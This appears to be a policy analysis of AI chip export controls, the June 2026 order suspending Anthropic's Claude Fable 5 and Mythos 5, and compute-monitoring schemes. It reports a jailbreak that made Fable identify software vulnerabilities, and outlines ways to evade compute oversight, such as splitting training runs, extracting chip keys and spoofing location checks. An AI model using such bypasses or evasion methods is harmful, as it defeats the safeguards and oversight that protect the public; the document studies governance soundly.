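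The shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. The United States has about five times China's AI computing capacity, but according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Fudan University, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March on Arena, a benchmark in which people choose between two models' answers. CSIS also puts the American lead at months, not years. Arena probably understates the gap, because it barely tests the long, difficult tasks that frontier models can now do. Chinese developers have also found ways to use compute more efficiently, and American companies accuse some of them of training models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). Some may also have used better chips than the controls allow. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on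 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

No one can know how good Chinese models would be without the controls. I think this evidence suggests that the controls have delayed Chinese models' capabilities by months, and have had a larger effect on how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve.

The effect on AI development worldwide is probably much smaller. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue, because customers were already waiting for more chips than Nvidia could supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, the chips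 that Chinese companies lose will go to someone else, quite possibly an American frontier developer, and the controls will change who trains models more than how much training takes place.

### Denial is different from a conditional offer

A government can give a buyer a reason to be careful by supplying chips on condition that the buyer behaves safely, but refusing chips to a rival outright gives the rival no such reason.

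Suppose access to American chips would add $2 billion a year to a Chinese developer's profits, and proper safety testing would cost it $300 million. If the US government refuses the chips either way, testing gains the developer nothing. Now suppose the government supplies them, never cuts off a developer that tests, and has a 60% chance of cutting off one that doesn't. Skipping the tests then has an expected cost of

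0.6 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion,

so the developer tests. But if a careful developer also has a 50% chance of losing its chips, because of a trade dispute or a change of mind in the White House, skipping the tests raises the risk by only 10 percentage points. The expected cost falls to $200 million, and the developer skips them.

No export licence made public so far has offered chips in return for safe AI development. The H200 rule required exporters to show that American customers would not go short, and an independent American laboratory had to check that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Buyers had to describe their physical security and screen their remote users. BIS's conditions for case-by-case review did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report incidents or admit a safety auditor. The government keeps individual licences confidential,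 so some could contain such terms, but there is no public sign that any do.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by letting data-centre operators exceed a country's quota if they met standards for cyber, physical and personnel security. These conditions improve safety by making it harder to steal model weights or divert chips, but they don't prevent a data centre's owner from training a dangerous model.

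One agreement did include a promise of responsible development. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances that they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. The public description is too general to show what would count as a breach. Still, the agreement suggests that a government can get a foreign AI company to accept duties about its conduct in return for access to American technology. The next step would be to specify tests and make continued chip supplies conditional on passing them.

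A safety condition in export law would miss the companies that matter most, because Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips to OpenAI or Google for use in the United States. A government that wanted to restrain these companies by limiting their access to chips would need a domestic law.

### The costs of using the lever

American chips give the US leverage only while China needs them. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. That figure counts chips rather than computing power, so it overstates how far China has replaced Nvidia. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. The Chinese authorities' reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 suggests that they would accept worse chips now to become independent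 later. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, American chips will remain valuable to China for some time, though offering them would probably give the US less leverage each year.

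China can also restrict exports that other countries depend on. It produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use in radar and power electronics, and most of the world's refined rare earths, which go into motors and weapons. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to that month's chip rules, according to Holland & Knight (2024). In October 2025 it announced rare-earth controls that would have applied to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much like the American foreign direct product rule.

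This retaliation worked. Under a one-year truce agreed in November 2025, China suspended its new rare-earth controls and its ban on the three metals, and the United States suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The suspension of the metals ban was due to end in late November 2026, days after the new American rule took effect. NDTV reported that China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, though analysts thought Beijing might hold back to protect the truce. Any country that uses chips as leverage against China therefore has to be ready to lose access to some minerals, and the United States has already shown that it will suspend a control to regain access.

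After reversals like those over the H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule, a Chinese buyer has little reason to accept inspections or tests in return for chips that another reversal could take away.

Some members of Congress want to make the controls harder to undo. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked for four chip-control bills to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms exports. This would make a promise to withhold chips more credible but a promise to supply them less credible, because Congress could still block sales to a developer that met every safety condition.

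## What happened when export law was used against a released model?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export law, which it also uses to restrict chip shipments to other countries, to two AI models that an American company was offering over the internet. Within hours, nobody in the world could use them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time export controls were enforced to control access to an AI model.

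### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might therefore gain some of the hacking abilities reserved for Mythos users.

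Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon reported a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that they had used to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

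Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text published by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone.

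On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. This makes sense only if the government cared more about who used a model than about how well it was protected. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### How answering a question could be an export

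Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can use these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the order applied worldwide, even to a user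 in Canada, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for such a requirement on these grounds.

The order relied on the deemed export rule to reach people inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to China. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are US citizens or permanent residents, because they don't count as foreign persons.

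This idea fits model weights fairly well, because someone who has them has the technology itself. But users of a hosted model send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of the model's technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It had earlier advised that renting out computing power is not an export, and that advice also covered online software, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the law did not already cover it.

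The government could argue that the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items. An answer containing code for a missile guidance system, Just Security's example, might well qualify. But this argument would justify controlling only particular answers, and the letter covered both models entirely. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the models from giving dangerous answers.

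Another possible argument is that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. So the government's authority was probably much stronger over Anthropic's foreign staff than over its customers.

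Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later. Courts seldom rule on orders that are no longer in force, so the legal question may stay open until BIS sends another such letter.

### Was Fable unusually dangerous?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

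Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists supported its position. On 14 June, SC Media reported, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders eventually backed it, according to the Atlantic Council. They had their own reason to object, since network defenders were among those who lost access to the models.

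The government published no evidence for its view. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of the Commerce Department that tests models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the changes it made in June, and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

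Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer the government's concern. If researchers found a narrow jailbreak within days, someone might later find a broader one that unlocked abilities other models lacked. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find such "universal" jailbreaks, but the same is true of its competitors' models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities, so it acted against only one source of any danger.

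### The terms of Fable's return

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the new classifier made the world only slightly safer.

The conditions for lifting the controls came out of private talks. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. By its own account, Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to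 provide staff and computing power to help test them.

These duties are about as vague as those in the White House Accord three months later. For example, neither account specifies how early the access must be or what counts as adequate cooperation. But the Accord has no penalty, whereas Anthropic knows what the Commerce Department can do if it doesn't comply.

That penalty can be large. Suppose a model earns its developer $30 million a day in profit. An 18-day shutdown would cost

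18 × $30 million = $540 million.

The developer in the first section stood to gain $200 million by skipping safety tests. The threat of such a shutdown would deter it if skipping the tests raised the chance of a shutdown by more than 37 percentage points. The actual loss would be smaller if customers switched to the developer's older models, as Anthropic's customers could. But the penalty would take effect immediately, without years of litigation.

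The threat will make developers more careful only if they think carelessness triggers it. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official said the company's unwillingness to address the problem had damaged trust. The official may have been right, but another developer could reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the White House would protect it more than better safeguards would.

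Other developers seem to have taken notice. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. It may have done so even without the action against Anthropic, since it was already working with officials on the voluntary pre-release review that Trump had ordered on 2 June. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. If a company that declines the review risks a letter like Anthropic's, the review is not really voluntary.

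### The missing rules

Until this order, the US government had no obvious way to force a frontier model off the market quickly. It acted in one evening, far faster than the European Commission has under the AI Act, but Anthropic had no public rule setting out what would trigger the order or end it.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for those rules. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they requested the evidence behind the order, the criteria for rescinding it, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that BIS had skipped the review by other departments that ordinary licence applications go through, and said the law did not require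 it.

Anthropic also had no good way to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers under the Act, as Legion LegalTech did, but this is harder to show than that an agency ignored the evidence.

The Atlantic Council's article proposes three reforms. The government would publish criteria for restricting a model, including which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the models, and BIS could restrict one only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. To suspend a widely used model, the government would also have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and inform Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials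 renewed it with new evidence.

Requiring a written CAISI finding is probably the most useful of these proposals. If CAISI's researchers thought as highly of Fable's safeguards as Anthropic says, they might have refused to write one. The 30-day limit would not have affected this order, which lasted 18 days, but it would prevent a temporary ban from becoming permanent by neglect. Requiring evidence of ongoing harm goes too far, because the government would have to wait until attackers were already using a dangerous model. A credible risk of severe harm would be a better standard.

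The article also acknowledges that its plan may lead developers to stop telling CAISI about their models' weaknesses, because CAISI's findings could lead to a ban. It therefore argues that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. In practice, the government would need a legal right to test the models.

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. By late July, Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick, had co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece opposed to the bill, says that it would make companies build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Anthropic turned off a hosted model within hours without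 such a law, so rules on when the government may order a shutdown are more urgent than a requirement to build the mechanism.

### Customers who look elsewhere

The order also made American models look unreliable to foreign customers. Lawfare reports that a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". A company that takes this advice would be beyond the reach of a future order, even a well-justified one, and the United States has the same problem with export controls on chips.

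### Models kept inside the company

Export law applies to a model that a developer uses only internally, but mainly by restricting foreign employees' access to it. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. American citizens and permanent residents could have kept training the models, given them more autonomy or used them to help build their successors. An order like this could badly disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreigners, but it could not force the laboratory to stop this work.

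Using export law against a released model might encourage secrecy. A developer that expects the government to intervene after a release may keep its best model in-house for longer, where customers and outside researchers cannot find its flaws.

### Models that are already public

Export law is weakest against open-weight models. The export regulations exempt published software, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of the most powerful models, also exempted published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security could try to stop an American developer before it published its weights, but the developer might argue that this violated its right to free speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, and it is unclear whether that protection extends to weights.

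After a model is published, an order could stop only further official downloads. If the developer is foreign, BIS may not be able to do even that. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is based in Beijing, and the June order did not restrict it.

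## Can computing power be monitored and limited after it is sold?

The order against Fable came after Anthropic had finished training the model. A government that could watch and limit large training runs could act before there were any weights to copy. Export licences give governments some control over who buys advanced chips, but a chip works for years after the sale, and its owner can move it, rent it out or use it for something else.

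Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. And counting operations gives regulators a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. Control is also easier because so few companies make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could produce circuits finer than 14 nanometres.

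### Thresholds in law

Some laws already use compute to decide which developers have special duties. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

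To see how large such a training run is, suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Then 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses 42 megawatts throughout, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 1% of that, so by the deterrence condition the fine alone would not persuade a developer to accept a long delay.

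The threshold also loses its meaning over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If this algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years. The same 30,000 chips could then finish in eleven days, and the developer would be far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

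The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, the capability in the example would need 3 × 10²⁵ operations at the slow end of that range and 3.6 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, at the fast end. The estimate also comes from tests of how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, which may be a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for hacking or biological skills falls.

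Meanwhile, Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier training doubled about every six months, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year. Some researchers want to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason, but that would leave more of the efficient models below it. Lowering it far enough to catch small dangerous models would burden many harmless academic and business projects. A threshold therefore works better for choosing which models to test than for measuring danger.

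### Reports by developers

The least intrusive method is to ask developers how much compute they used. This is already done, but a report shows only what the company claims. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the figures or to detect unreported training runs.

Reporting is still somewhat useful with companies that mostly obey the law. They can be penalized for false statements, and California protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. A report also puts a company's figure on record, so an inspector can later compare it with chip purchases and electricity bills.

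### Identity checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, for billing. In a "know your customer" check, named after the banking rule, the provider also finds out who the customer is and who owns it. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at any code or data.

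The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies has put a version of this into practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says chip exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including how it checks for indirect Chinese ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers rented chips used to train models that will go to Chinese companies. But these checks are for a customer's nationality, so they would not reveal that an American or French customer had started a dangerous training run.

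Identity checks also miss developers that own their data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do. Other developers can split their work between providers. The open model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could in theory present such a run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. The providers would notice nothing unusual unless they shared their records.

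A provider can also guess what a customer is doing from the chips' power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and honest customers could trigger many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of other jobs, and one job in a thousand was a large training run, there would be about fifty false alarms for every correct one.

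### Chip registries

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from the factory until its destruction. It could show that a company had bought enough chips for a frontier training run, even if the company never rented chips or reported the run. Ansari considers a registry achievable in the near term because so few factories make these chips, but no government has a complete one.

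Governments have begun to collect some of the same information. Under the November rule, American companies can send chips to their own operations in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they report each transaction monthly. The reports give the product, quantity, computing performance, destination and parties, but National Law Review's summary does not mention serial numbers, without which an official could not follow a particular chip. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

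A registry entry is only as accurate as the last report. If an owner sells 1,000 chips to a smuggler and keeps them on its books, someone has to inspect the site to find out that they are missing.

### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, all without new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify international AI agreements says that inspections could begin almost immediately if the countries involved agreed to give access. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American research group that favours an international halt to the development of very powerful AI.

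An inspection shows only what was in the building that day, and the owner can move chips in before a visit and out afterwards. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that it had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American investigators were not satisfied. Short-notice visits and inspectors who do not work for the seller would help.

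Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, either. Most chips that run a finished model for customers can also train a new one. MIRI suggests designing chips that can only run models, but a determined government might still be able to do some training on the specialised chips now sold for that purpose.

Inspectors can also find undeclared data centres through power records and infrared images taken from above, which show electricity use and heat. These methods cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

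### Checking a chip's location

A chip can help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t kilometres

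away. A reply to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow network or a dishonest owner can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but neither can make it look closer.

This calculation holds only if the reply comes from the right chip. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it elsewhere. A computer in Singapore could then send the reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

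Location checks are cheap by industry standards. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. Google was already tracking the chips in its own data centres by 2025, according to two people familiar with its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

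Nvidia sells chips to other companies, so its own system matters more for enforcement. The customer installs a program called Fleet Intelligence, which reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program was mostly voluntary at first, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the program at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then the program covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, while Nvidia ships millions a year.

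TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. But Nvidia has leverage because it can sell its scarce chips to someone else. For cloud companies in Southeast Asia, it had reportedly already made Fleet Intelligence a condition of official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips.

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check while training a model for a company in Beijing, because it is where its owner says it is.

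### Hardware that limits or attests to use

The most intrusive methods would build the rules into the chip. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, so a regulator could in principle add up the counts and compare them with a developer's report. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner who can alter the chip's built-in software could probably falsify the counts.

A trusted execution environment is harder to cheat because it is a sealed part of a processor where even the machine's owner cannot read or change the program. The processor can sign a statement about what it ran, which is called attestation. A developer could use this to prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Commercial versions already protect cloud customers' data. But frontier training uses thousands of chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that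 Nvidia's version did not yet support work spread across several.

A developer could also save copies of the weights at regular intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would pick some of these segments, repeat the calculations on hardware that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

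1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching the developer, however long the run was. But this only finds false entries in a log, and a developer could leave a whole cluster of chips out of the log, so the inspector also needs a complete list of the chips. Researchers have described such protocols but have not yet made them secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

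Chips could also be designed to work only with permission. In one design, each chip needs a fresh digital licence from a regulator every so often, and an expired licence cuts its speed to 1%. The 96-day run in the example would then take 26 years. Another design scatters 10,000 tiny off-switches across the chip so that nobody can easily remove them all. At 40,000 transistors each, the switches would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Both designs are still proposals, and Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough. If they started in January 2027, it would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035.

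These chips would also have to resist tampering by their owners, though Ansari argues that they don't need to be unbreakable. A company will comply if tampering costs more than obeying. A government with a specialised laboratory could open up a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for the damage. A government would be more dangerous if it planted a flaw in the design or at the factory, because this would affect every chip in the production run.

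### American chip-security legislation

The Chip Security Act would require some location checks on exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require tracking technology or remote shutdown, and it let companies comply through their existing security practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

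The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this and had put nothing in writing. Its announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account easy to believe.

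By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final text, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

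The law's effect will depend largely on the Commerce Department, which Eastland says would have to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft that Foster discussed in November allowed inspections, signed statements by companies or signals from the chips. If the department accepts signed statements, the law will add little to what exporters already have to tell it. Signals would be much harder to evade. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found them to be the cheapest option.

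The Act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* pointed out that an earlier draft also did not specify what would happen to a buyer who faked the signals. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, relies on whistleblowers instead of signals. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that they could receive 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. If the government fined a smuggler $200 million for diverting $100 million worth of chips, an employee who reported it could earn $20 million to $60 million. Such a reward might raise the chance of detection more than another inspector would. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

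### Chips and capabilities that escape the count

New rules do little about chips already in unknown hands. The median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone is more than four times the number in the example. Smugglers will not install Nvidia's tracking program. A registry with location checks could at least show which registered chips had stopped responding. The older chips will matter less as they wear out and faster ones replace them.

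Developers can also spread a training run over several sites so that none of them looks large. The 30,000 chips in the example could be split among 40 data centres of 750 each. Chips normally have to exchange data constantly during training, which is slow over long distances, but newer methods need far less communication. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained across continents, and its sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. The run used about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works for frontier models, but it weakens the case for limiting how fast chips can exchange data. The November rule on remote access partly addresses the problem by counting linked data centres together.

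Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer can also train a very large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold. California's law partly closes this loophole because it applies to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, even if they don't release it. It would not cover another company that copied the model's abilities through its public answers. Models can also perform better when they use more compute on each question, which thresholds for training compute don't count.

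Finally, the controls depend on who makes the chips. China's own chipmakers have no reason to install an American location check or off-switch, and every Chinese company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei escapes the controls. Ansari warns that the leverage to require such hardware may be gone by the time engineers finish it. Very strict export controls could hasten that loss. He cites a game-theoretic model in which they speed up the rival's own chip industry, while very lenient ones allow constant evasion.

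### Privacy, sabotage and concentrated power

Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal commercial secrets, and a government could use them to watch its critics. The designers reply that a verifier needs much less than full access. Attestation can confirm one fact about a training run without revealing the rest. MIRI proposes giving verifiers temporary access to sample work so they can learn what power and network activity look like during harmless use, and later monitor only those signals. Such indirect signals are easier to fake.

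One objection is that any built-in control invites sabotage, because hackers and foreign intelligence services would target it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that checking a chip's location by timing a signal requires neither a backdoor nor an off-switch. This is a good answer for location checks but not for remote licences, where an attacker who stole the regulator's key or blocked its messages might be able to slow down thousands of data centres at once.

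Trade associations also want proof that location checks work at a global scale before Congress requires them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test the system at that scale without deploying it. A gradual start would address both concerns, and Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds could be that start.

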